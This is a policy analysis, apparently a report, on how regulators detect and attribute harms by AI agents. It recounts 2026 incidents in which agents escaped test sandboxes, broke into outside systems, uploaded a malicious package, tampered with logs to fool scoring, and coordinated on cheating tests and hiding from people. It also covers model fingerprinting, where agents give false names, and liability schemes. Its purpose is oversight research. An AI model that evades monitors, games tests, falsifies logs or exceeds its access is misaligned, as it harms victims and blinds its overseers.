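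Logs may also be unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs to trick the system that scored their test. An honest company could therefore give an inspector false records without knowing it.

### Break-ins that came to light because someone searched

Anthropic began searching two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that provides test environments, had left a connection open. Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three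 organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

In one incident, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's security software removed it automatically after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. The removal did not lead back to Anthropic, which discovered the incident only through its own review and then told PyPI what had happened.

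The six runs were about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. An inspector who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had a 4% chance of picking at least one of them, and would have needed to read about 15,400 for a 50% chance. Anthropic found all six within two days because it knew from the Hugging Face attack what to look for and could search everything. A regulator that wants to find rare incidents should probably ask for a full search rather than read a sample.

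A search also uncovered the Medicare case. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went back through billions of training and test runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded that an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and messages that a minister released on 23 November, makes it possible to break down the 97 days between the break-in and its public disclosure. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the break-in and another 29 to report it to the government, and the public found out 14 days later.

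OpenAI sent its notice to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. Australia's signals intelligence agency heard on 15 September, and the prime minister's office on 19 September. By then a ministerial adviser had said OpenAI might publish first, and Services Australia's security chief had said he would ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A developer's prompt report can still reach the right officials late, and officials may have their own reasons to delay telling the public.

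At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The information the agent took was not very sensitive. OpenAI said it included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

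OpenAI has since become faster at disclosing incidents. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told the state of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours, which Kwon attributed to monitoring the models in real time. This is weak evidence of a lasting change, because it is a single case and the company was under heavy public criticism at the time. The search for older incidents continues, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that it covers the period back to November 2025.

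### Outsiders who went looking

The German case is the only one in the table that outside researchers exposed. From May, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a small website for programmers that anyone can edit, to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding from people. The site's moderator started deleting the pages in June, and the agents made backups. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) puts the total at 15,000 to 18,000 edits. The harm was obvious to the moderator, but that did not bring OpenAI's role to public attention.

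Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the pages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. Their search was in effect a police patrol by private citizens with no legal powers and no access to any developer. Seetharaman and Satter describe in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* how the pair connected the pages to OpenAI. About half of the agents had given themselves names like "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs pointed to a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards.

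These clues were persuasive together, though none would prove much alone, since anyone can choose a username and many companies rent Microsoft's servers. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident. The researchers were lucky that the agents wrote in public and used revealing names. The same search would have found nothing in the Medicare case, where the agent left no public messages that anyone has described.

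OpenAI had known about the German website for weeks by then, according to two people who spoke to Seetharaman and Satter. Four people told them that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026) reports that OpenAI had filed an incident report with EU regulators by 7 September, three days after the story appeared. If the two sources are right, OpenAI discovered the hijacking itself, but publicity may have prompted its report to regulators. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament called on the AI Office to act.

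### What METR's inquiry could settle

METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack in August at OpenAI's request. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning. They found that some 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They also found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. This corrected the common explanation that the agents broke in to steal answers, which they already had a way to produce.

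The inquiry could establish much less about OpenAI's own conduct. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces METR's statement, the inquiry focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. Mission Local gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, but neither period includes the first warning signs in May. Mission Local also reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well the safeguards had worked, how far security had failed or how well OpenAI had responded. A regulator would need to examine those matters to decide whether the company had broken a duty.

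A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, rather than the investigators, for these terms and wanted them to have the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. METR itself has called for independent inquiries into the most serious incidents. Such inquiries would help explain incidents that somebody has already found, but an inquiry that begins after a public disclosure can't show how to find the next incident.

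### The official inquiries

Authorities mostly acted after the companies or the press made the cases public. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and sued OpenAI in November. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for records but, according to Mission Local, got little. The US Senate and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, have their own inquiries. The European Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in August and again in November. Australia set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

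These inquiries can still uncover new violations. OpenAI's answers to the Commission, or the documents it must produce in the Californian lawsuit, might reveal a skipped safeguard that nobody outside the company suspects. A regulator would then have detected the violation, even though someone else detected the incident.

### An accident is not yet a violation

No one has proven that any of the break-ins involved a breach of a safety duty. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. If the official is right, OpenAI didn't break the reporting rule by sending no report.

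In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) reached a less certain conclusion in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They doubted that the attack met every condition of the law's provision on deceptive models, partly because public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR and Redwood published their evidence of log tampering on 26 August, after both this analysis and the hearing, and it strengthens the case that the agents deceived their developer. The condition about catastrophic risk is still the hardest to meet.

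OpenAI may also have broken promises in its own safety framework, which SB 53 makes binding. The attorney general's claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents is an allegation until a court rules on it. OpenAI's report to the EU is not an admission, and specialists disagree about whether the AI Act covers agents that escape from tests. In October, the Australian government was still considering whether the Medicare break-in had been illegal. Anthropic's description of a misunderstanding with a contractor could support a claim of carelessness, but carelessness breaches a safety duty only if the law or the company's own binding promises required more care.

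These cases are therefore better evidence about how people detect harm than about how they detect violations such as a skipped test, which leaves no traces on a victim's computer.

### The break-ins that nobody noticed

A list of discovered break-ins can't show what share of all break-ins go undiscovered. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, though some may not have involved outside victims. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, so the cases in the table are a small and probably unusual selection.

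Hugging Face is also an unusual victim. It is a technology company with automated monitoring and staff who could analyse an attack by AI agents, and the agents that attacked it were very active. A hospital or a small charity might have noticed nothing, like the two organisations that Anthropic reached.

The numbers of disclosed incidents also don't allow a fair comparison between developers, because a developer that has searched less will have fewer incidents to disclose, whether or not its agents are better contained. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on its search for old incidents. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no break-ins at Australian government websites.

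OpenAI could help outsiders estimate how often victims notice such activity by publishing how many of the 100 or more organisations it contacted already knew about it. That figure would cover only the incidents OpenAI found, and victims may be more or less likely to notice the ones it missed. Among the victims in the table, the two that Anthropic reached did not know, and Medicare's operator apparently didn't either.

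## How can a regulator deter violations it cannot pin on one developer?

If OpenAI had kept quiet about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, an authority might have known about the harm but not whom to fine. Environmental economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s, because a polluted river may have dozens of farms along it and a regulator can't easily tell which ones are responsible. One of their solutions is to charge every farm for the river's total pollution.

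### How attribution fails

A victim may not know which AI model did the damage, as with the hospital whose patient files an unidentified agent copied.

In other cases the victim knows the model but not the company that ran it. This is a particular problem with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Even if the victim can identify such a model from a log, there may be thousands of possible operators.

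A regulator may also know every company involved but not which of them was at fault. Take the wholesaler whose agent deleted a hospital's order for medicines. The developer may have trained a model that guesses when it should ask. Another company may have made it guess more often by fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular job). The wholesaler may have given it access to records it didn't need, and an employee may have typed a careless instruction. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. They argue that it isn't solved by the EU AI Act's requirement that providers disclose information to the companies that use their models. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI companies reveal too little about their testing and safety measures for anyone to establish liability easily.

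Sometimes no single company has made a mistake. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, give the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and pushed up prices without any explicit coordination. They criticise the European Commission's draft guidelines for reporting serious incidents with high-risk AI systems because the draft assumes that one system caused each incident. (They expected the guidelines to apply from August 2026. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.)

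Poor attribution generally weakens reports more than it weakens inspections of a developer's practices. If five developers are equally likely to have caused a harm, an authority that fines one of them will be wrong four times out of five. An inspector who finds a skipped test doesn't have to trace any harm to a developer. In the earlier worked example, poor attribution therefore cut the value of reports by two-thirds but didn't change the value of inspections.

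Some reports do identify the developer. An employee who reports a skipped test names the company, so the authority doesn't have to trace the violation. Inspections, meanwhile, can miss the company responsible, because an authority can't inspect a company it has never heard of. If a small firm downloads an open-weight model, strips out its safeguards and uses it to attack banks, the authority would learn from inspecting the original developer only whether that developer released the model carefully.

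Inspections also work poorly when harm comes from several systems interacting. An inspector could visit every fuel company in Germany and miss the problem because each company's algorithm was working as intended. A motorist who complained about prices would have noticed it. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the EU to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a clear way to report such cases.

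Inspectors may still learn what to look for from a report that doesn't identify the developer. If an authority knows when an attack took place and which passwords the agents stole, it can ask all five developers to search their logs from that time for those passwords.

### Why shared blame makes people careless

Economists first analysed this problem inside companies. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups in which people can observe what the group produces but not how hard each member works. A member who slacks off bears only part of the loss, so every member has a reason to do too little.

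Suppose four partners split their firm's income equally. Each can make an effort that costs her 4 and adds 10 to that income. She would receive only 2.5 of the 10, so she doesn't make the effort, even though the firm would gain more than it costs her.

Unequal shares don't solve the problem. If income falls by 10, nobody knows who slacked off, so a rule that deters all four partners has to cut every partner's pay by at least 4. Those cuts total at least 16, but a partnership that pays out exactly what it earns can't cut pay by more than the 10 it lost.

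Sharing would work in this example if effort cost only 2. But *Moral hazard in teams*, lecture notes by Border (2004) that fill in gaps in Holmstrom's proof, shows that sharing always fails when people can vary their effort by small amounts. At the best level of effort, slightly more would cost as much as it earns, so deterring each of four partners from doing slightly less requires pay cuts totaling four times the lost income.

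Holmstrom's solution is to stop paying out exactly what the team earns. Each partner could receive a bonus large enough to make their effort worthwhile if the team's income reaches a target, and nothing if it doesn't. A partner who slacks off then loses her whole bonus. Someone outside the team has to keep the money when the team misses the target, since the partners would otherwise be tempted to share it. Holmstrom argues that this gives companies owned by people other than their workers an advantage over partnerships.

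The solution assumes that people care only about their average payoff. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that it doesn't generally work for people who dislike risk. Among contracts that pay out exactly what the team earns, the one that works most widely is a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one when results are poor. A regulator would struggle to explain to the public why it had spared one developer.

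### Charging every developer for the total harm

A regulator is outside the industry and can keep the money, so it can use Holmstrom's solution. *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson 1985, published in a journal in 1988) applied it to farms. Rain washes soil and chemicals from many fields into the same river. An authority can measure the pollution in the river, but measuring what each farm adds would cost too much, and the amount also varies with the weather.

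Segerson proposed that each suspected farm should pay an amount that depends on the pollution in the whole river. This is an ambient charge. Farm i pays

Tᵢ = tᵢ × (x − x̄) + kᵢ  if x is above x̄

Tᵢ = tᵢ × (x − x̄)  if x is at or below x̄

where x is the measured pollution, x̄ is the target, tᵢ is a rate per unit of pollution and kᵢ is a fixed penalty for missing the target. If pollution is below the target, the first term is negative and the farm receives money. The authority can use the rate alone, the penalty alone or both.

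To apply this to AI, which is an analogy rather than anything Segerson had in mind, let x be the total harm in dollars that developers' models cause in a year. The right rate follows from comparing what society wants with what a developer wants. Write H for the expected total harm, aᵢ for the care that developer i takes, and Cᵢ(aᵢ) for what that care costs. Society does best when harm and the cost of care add up to as little as possible. At that point, a little more care by developer i would cost exactly as much as the harm it prevented:

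Cᵢ′(aᵢ) = −∂H/∂aᵢ

A developer that faces only the rate tᵢ, with no fixed penalty, wants to minimise tᵢ × (H − x̄) + Cᵢ(aᵢ). It therefore stops adding care when

Cᵢ′(aᵢ) = −tᵢ × ∂H/∂aᵢ

The two conditions match only if tᵢ is 1, so every developer has to pay a full dollar for each extra dollar of total harm, whoever caused it. At a rate of 0.25, a developer would ignore any precaution that cost more than 25 cents per dollar of harm prevented, even though society would benefit from every precaution that cost less than a dollar.

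The target x̄ doesn't appear in the second condition. It affects how much a developer pays but not how much the developer saves by taking more care, so the authority can adjust the target to raise or lower every developer's payment without changing their behaviour.

### Four developers and one bill

Suppose there are four developers. If none of them takes care, their models cause an expected $50 million of harm a year. Care costs each developer $4 million a year and reduces the expected harm by $10 million. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

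| Rule | What a developer saves by taking care | Do developers take care? | Expected harm | Expected payments by all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0 | No | 50 | 0 |
| The four split the harm equally | 2.5 | No | 50 | 50 |
| Each pays the whole harm | 10 | Yes | 10 | 40 |
| Each pays the harm above a target of 10 and receives the difference when harm is lower | 10 | Yes | 10 | 0 |

A shared fine fails here even though the industry pays for all the harm it does. A developer that spends $4 million on care saves only $2.5 million in fines, and its rivals get the rest of the benefit. Under the full charge it saves $10 million, so all four developers take care, and $16 million of precautions prevents $40 million of harm.

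The developers then pay $40 million a year for $10 million of harm. Compensating the victims takes only a quarter of that money, and the government has to keep the rest. With a target of $10 million, the developers pay nothing on average, but in a year with no harm the government owes each of them $10 million. Segerson warns that such subsidies can far exceed the benefit of the improvement because every participant gets credit for all of it. Combining a lower rate with a fixed penalty would reduce the subsidies.

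In this example, any rate above 40% would be enough, since care costs 40% of the harm it prevents, but the authority would have to know that figure. Segerson lists the need for such information as one of the main disadvantages of ambient charges, because an authority may have to estimate the cost of precautions, the damage from pollution and the effect of each farm on the river. If an authority can measure the harm in dollars and charges the full amount, it doesn't need to know what care costs, because each developer will weigh that cost against the harm prevented, as society would.

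Ambient charges also interfere little with how companies work. The authority checks the river rather than the farms, and each farmer can choose the cheapest way to keep it clean. An AI developer could similarly decide for itself whether to improve containment, do more testing or run fewer agents.

### Fixed penalties, threats and laboratory tests

A fixed penalty for exceeding a limit needs to be large if one developer has little influence over the total, although it looks simpler than a charge that varies with the harm. If taking care costs a developer $4 million and lowers the chance of exceeding the limit by two percentage points, the penalty has to be at least $200 million.

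A fixed penalty on every developer when the group exceeds a limit can also fail because developers expect each other not to take care. Suppose the four developers can stay within the limit only if all of them take care, and each pays $10 million if they exceed it. A developer that expects the other three to take care will spend $4 million to avoid the penalty. But if it expects even one of them not to, it expects to pay the penalty anyway and has no reason to spend the $4 million. All four may take care, or none may, depending on what they expect of each other. With a charge proportional to the harm, taking care reduces a developer's charge by $10 million whatever the others do.

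This difference may help explain why fixed group penalties have done poorly in laboratory experiments. *Nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson and Wu, 2006) reports poor results from several attempts to make them work, including one by the economist Spraggon. It also notes that many combinations of choices can be stable under such a penalty. The experiments are evidence against fixed penalties, but they leave open how well proportional charges would work.

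Segerson and Wu prefer to threaten a charge. In their model, an authority gives farmers a chance to meet a pollution target voluntarily. If they miss it, the authority pays for information about their farms and imposes a permanent ambient charge. The threat alone can make farmers meet the target at the lowest possible cost, so the authority never has to collect the charge or pay for the information.

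The timing of the charge matters a great deal. If it covers only the period after the farmers miss the target, they may settle for missing it, or some may rely on the efforts of others. If it also covers the period in which they missed it, the authority can design the charge so that the only stable outcome is for every farmer to do their part. Because most taxes can't be retroactive, a legislature that wanted to threaten AI developers in this way would probably have to enact the charge in advance and make it depend on the first year's harm.

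### What could go wrong with an ambient charge

Ambient charges can be very unfair to careful companies. If one of the four developers takes care and the others don't, the expected harm is $40 million. The careful developer has spent $4 million on safety and must also pay $40 million (or $30 million with a target of $10 million), almost all of it for harm its rivals caused. Segerson suggests that the authority could set different rates to reward "good" polluters, but to do this for AI developers it would first need inspections to find out which were good, and the charge was meant to replace inspections.

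Farmers can escape an ambient charge only by giving up farming. A careful AI developer with careless rivals might leave the market or move abroad, so the charge could drive out the company the regulator most wants to keep.

Collusion is a more serious problem. Each extra dollar of harm costs the four developers four dollars between them. If they cooperate, they will be willing to spend up to four dollars either to prevent that harm, which is wasteful but safe, or to hide it.

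The Medicare break-in became public because OpenAI searched its own records. Under an ambient charge, reporting it would have raised every developer's bill, so the whole industry would have preferred silence. A farm regulator can take its own river samples, but an AI regulator gets most of its information about break-ins from the companies that would have to pay. It could survey hospitals and banks instead, but it would miss incidents the victims hadn't noticed. It would also have to distinguish harm by AI agents from harm by human hackers, which still requires some attribution.

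A developer may also be unable to pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic may have cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of an AI disaster as costly as Katrina, and a developer could pay at most $50 billion. The expected charge should be $125 million a year, but the developer will count only $50 million, because it would go bankrupt beyond that. So it will reject a precaution that costs $80 million a year and removes the risk.

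Charging every developer for the whole disaster makes insolvency more likely. Four developers that could each afford a quarter of the $125 billion would all go bankrupt, including any that had been careful, if each owed the full amount.

Very rare harms may also have little influence on managers. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, a manager who expects to leave in five years has a 95% chance of leaving before the company has to pay for one. A perfectly rational company would still take the risk into account, but a company competing hard for customers may not. The authority could charge for near misses, which happen more often but are easier to hide.

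An ambient charge therefore suits harms that are frequent, moderate in size and countable by someone other than the developers. Automated attempts to break into bank accounts might qualify, because banks keep their own records of them. A single escape by an AI agent, visible only to its developer, would not qualify.

### Other ways to deal with an unknown culprit

The alternatives differ mainly in what an authority or victim has to establish before anyone pays.

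| Approach | What someone must establish | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on practices | That a developer broke the rule | Existing AI law, including SB 53 |
| Ambient charge | The total harm and the list of developers | Farm pollution |
| Market-share liability | The type of product and each company's share of the market | Medicines |
| Joint liability | The model and the companies that contributed to the harm | Proposals for AI |
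| Industry-wide cover for unpaid damages | Which company was at fault | A proposal for AI |
| No-fault compensation | That an AI agent caused the loss | Policy options for AI |
| Leniency for the first to confess | Little at first, because a participant supplies the evidence | Price-fixing cartels |

Rules on practices avoid the attribution problem most completely. In the example, if an inspector had a 10% chance of catching a careless developer, the fine would have to be just over $40 million to make care worthwhile. Careful developers would pay nothing, and the authority could act before any harm occurred.

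The disadvantage is that someone has to write the right rule. Segerson objects to requiring all farms to use the same "best management practices" because the cheapest way to prevent pollution varies from farm to farm. She also criticises taxes on soil loss, because the land that erodes fastest isn't always what pollutes the river. A rule that counted the hours an AI developer spent on testing could fail in the same way, because a company can run many hours of easy tests.

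#### Market-share liability

Courts have sometimes allowed victims to recover damages without identifying the company that harmed them. The best-known case is Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1980. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriages and later linked to cancer in the daughters of women who took it. Many companies had made the drug, and Sindell couldn't establish which had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove it hadn't made the pills.

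This helps victims but may do little to deter violations. A developer with a quarter of the market pays for a quarter of the total harm, so in the example it saves $2.5 million by taking care, the same as under a shared fine. If the four developers had market shares of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, only the largest would save enough to justify spending $4 million on care.

Dividing liability by market share made sense for DES partly because the companies had made essentially the same drug. AI models differ in how dangerous they are, so a company with half of the customers may cause much less than half of the harm. The method also fails when the harm comes from an agent that a developer uses only internally, like those that attacked Hugging Face, because an internal model has no market share.

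#### Joint liability

Most proposals for AI concern harm to which several known companies contributed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted two model bills for American states. One, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. If the model was defective, the developer, distributors and deployers (the businesses that use it or offer it to others) would be jointly and severally liable for harm to which they contributed, so a victim could collect all the damages from any one of them.

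If a court found the developer 70% responsible for a hospital's $10 million loss and the wholesaler 30%, the hospital could demand all $10 million from the developer. The developer would then have to recover $3 million from the wholesaler. The hospital doesn't have to work out each company's share, because the companies, which know more about what happened, argue about that between themselves.

The bill also limits two common ways of escaping blame. A developer who claimed that someone else had substantially altered the model would have to prove both the alteration and that it caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't count as a substantial alteration. Developers also couldn't use contracts to shift their liability to customers.

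The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is stricter but covers only disasters, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage in a year. The frontier developers that contributed to a model would be liable even if they had been careful, while businesses and people who only used it would be exempt from this liability. A developer that published a model's weights would be responsible for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe within five years of the release, so a victim would not have to find the firm that had downloaded them. This might well discourage developers from releasing open-weight models. Some people would consider that a drawback, while others would consider it the purpose of the act.

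Both bills still require the victim to know which model caused the harm. The product liability bill lets a court draw conclusions against a developer that has lost its records, but only about whether the model was defective. Neither bill would help a hospital that can't tell which of five models copied its files.

Friedman proposes a different kind of joint liability, in which other frontier developers would pay whatever damages the responsible company couldn't. In the Katrina-sized disaster, if the responsible company could pay only $50 billion, three rivals splitting the remaining $75 billion equally would owe $25 billion each. If the company had a 0.1% chance of causing such a disaster each year, each rival's expected loss would be $25 million a year, so it would have a reason to watch the company and press it to be more careful.

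However, the rivals would face Holmstrom's problem again. A monitoring programme that cost $60 million a year would be worth $75 million to the three of them together but only $25 million to each, so they would need to agree to share the cost. Friedman suggests that developers could make safety agreements with each other, and that the law could exempt these from competition rules. But when developers met to make these agreements, they could also agree on what not to report.

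Friedman would base each company's share on its level of risk, using measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to check, but none of them falls when a company contains its agents better, so they would mostly reward developers for staying small. He also acknowledges that the scheme depends on courts first finding someone liable. It is designed for culprits that can't pay, so an authority that can't identify the culprit would need another method.

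#### Insurance and no-fault compensation

An insurer could do some of the monitoring. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends a legal requirement that would encourage the main AI developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one that they own together, to cover catastrophes. Insurers can refuse cover to companies with poor safety practices or charge them more. But they have also set prices too low to win customers, and have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not pay for the research.)

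If every plausible culprit belonged to the same insurer, that insurer could in principle compensate a victim without knowing which member was responsible. The law would have to entitle the victim to the money, because liability insurance normally pays only when somebody is liable.

No-fault compensation provides that entitlement. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes it as one of three approaches to harm by AI agents, alongside ordinary lawsuits and immunity for companies that accept measures such as audits. Victims receive money quickly because they don't have to prove who was at fault. By itself, this doesn't make developers more careful. If developers financed the compensation with equal contributions that rose with total harm, the contributions would work like the shared fine in the example, and taking care would again save a developer $2.5 million.

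When several companies contributed to a harm, the law can also specify which of them is liable to the victim. Haykel recounts how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether or not a chatbot had written it. The customer didn't have to find out who had built the chatbot. But the liable company may have little control over the model, in which case the developer has less reason to improve it.

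### Rewarding the first company to confess

Immunity for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess works because each member knows what the others did.

Some AI violations have the same structure. For example, a developer and a contractor that runs its tests might both know that an agent escaped, and break the law by not reporting it. If they have a 10% chance of being caught and would each then pay $10 million, silence costs each of them $1 million on average. If the authority promises to forgive the first to confess and to fine the other, confessing is the better choice for each of them, whatever the other does. If the contractor stays silent, the developer can confess and pay nothing. If the contractor is about to confess, the developer has to confess first or pay $10 million.

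A developer that acted alone has no accomplice who might confess first. If an unknown AI agent breaks into a hospital's systems and one of five developers is responsible, the four innocent developers have nothing to confess, and the guilty one knows it. The law could still give the guilty developer a reason to confess quickly by withdrawing the offer of leniency once an employee had reported the violation. Managers would then have to consider both whether the authority might trace the agent and whether one of their engineers would report the violation first.

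Leniency, like the discount for self-reporting, works badly when detection is weak. If the developer and the contractor trust each other, they may both prefer to stay silent.

An authority might do better by giving innocent companies a reason to help. Suppose the law charged all five developers for an unexplained break-in but released any that could show its agents weren't involved, as the court in Sindell's case released manufacturers that could prove they hadn't made the pills. The four innocent developers would want to share their logs, and the authority could concentrate on the fifth. But this would be fair only if an innocent developer could prove its innocence. One that had deleted its logs after a month, or whose agents had tampered with them, would look as guilty as the culprit.

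## What records would make a harm traceable to a developer?

Tracing a harm from a damaged computer back to a decision inside an AI company takes records from several organisations, some of which delete theirs within weeks. A developer that has deleted its logs can't prove its innocence, though the deletion can also protect it if it is guilty.

### An invented break-in

On 1 March, an AI agent logs in to a port company's systems with a password that an employee had left in a public file. It copies the shipping schedule and then deletes the original. The port notices on 6 March but does not know whose agent it was. A small firm that sells shipping forecasts had told the agent to collect schedules from the web. The firm ran it on a rented server and paid an AI developer for access to the model.

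According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), investigators in such cases need activity logs, documentation of the AI system and details of the tools it used. The table applies this list to the port and adds the records needed to trace the harm from one company to the next.

| What the investigator wants to know | Record | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
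| What the agent did | Login times, network addresses, commands | The port | The port decides |
| Who rented the server | Account and payment records | The cloud provider | Depends on the provider and local law |
| What the firm asked for | Instructions, permissions, the agent's actions | The forecasting firm | Usually the firm decides |
| What the model read and wrote | Prompts, reasoning, outputs | The developer, or another company that hosts the model | Often about a month |
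| Why the model behaved that way | Training changes, test results, approvals | The developer | Mostly the developer decides |

Each holder can point to the next one, so a single missing record can end the search.

### Recognising the model from the victim's side

The port might try to skip a few steps by identifying the model that attacked it. Several tests from 2026 suggest this is possible, but mostly under conditions the port wouldn't have.

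In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that offer an attacking agent fake credentials. To get them, the agent has to name its model and write short texts, such as a justification for a change to the system. Models differ in their wording, so the texts can identify the model even if the agent gives a false name. The method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. In a separate test, it identified the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, in 92% of runs. One clue was how long the agent waited before giving up on a stalled request.

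The names that agents gave were unreliable when taken at face value, as agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs. On one decoy, 13 of the 15 models at some point claimed to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a retired Anthropic model, so an investigator who believed them might have accused Anthropic of attacks by its competitors' models. Pasquini and colleagues did better by ignoring names that agents often gave falsely and taking the first plausible name left. This identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when they took the first name given.

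The port had only ordinary logs and no decoy. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier system, Trace, that used the commands an agent ran to identify the correct model family in 98% of sessions. Trace was tested on seven models in one scenario, and real attacks vary much more.

Website traffic reveals even less about the model. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used it to tell six web agents, ordinary crawlers and people apart with 100% accuracy. But three of the agents ran on the same OpenAI model, so the differences in their traffic must have come from their harnesses. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) similarly found that AI agents and simple scripted bots left identical network fingerprints when they used the same tools. The port might not even learn that an AI agent was responsible. In *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026), Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one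 of seven browsing agents.

A method with a 90% success rate can also be right much less often when it points to a particular developer. Suppose one of the 15 models is used in only 1% of attacks, and the method's errors are spread evenly over the wrong models. The method would correctly identify that model in 0.9% of all attacks and wrongly identify it in another 0.7%, so only 56% of accusations against its developer would be right.

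The attacker may also be using a model that isn't among the 15. If that were true of 30% of attacks, a method that always chose the closest known model would be right at most 63% of the time. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes LIDAR, a system that can recognise when a model is not on its list. But it works by giving the agent test tasks, which a victim can't do with an intruder.

Model recognition is too weak a basis for a fine, but investigators can use it to decide which developers to ask for their logs first.

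### Number plates for agents

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier. A second step, identity binding, would link the agent to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a vehicle registry links a number plate to an owner. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when the law required. If an agent created smaller agents to do parts of its task, the identifier could link them to the original.

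Chan and colleagues also want channels for people and other agents to report harmful agents. If a customs office and a shipping line had complained about the same identifier, the port's case would look less like an isolated accident. Such reports would be especially useful for agents that people run on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor them. But a report about an agent with no identifier may be impossible to follow up, and agents could flood the channel with convincing false reports.

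Websites could refuse to deal with agents that have no identifier. This wouldn't have stopped the agent at the port, because it logged in with an employee's password and looked like an employee. A criminal also has reason to use a stolen identifier or none. Identifiers would probably work better for agents that stray by accident, like those in the 2026 break-ins. Even then, a system outside the agent's control should attach the identifier, because an agent that gives false names can't be trusted to label itself.

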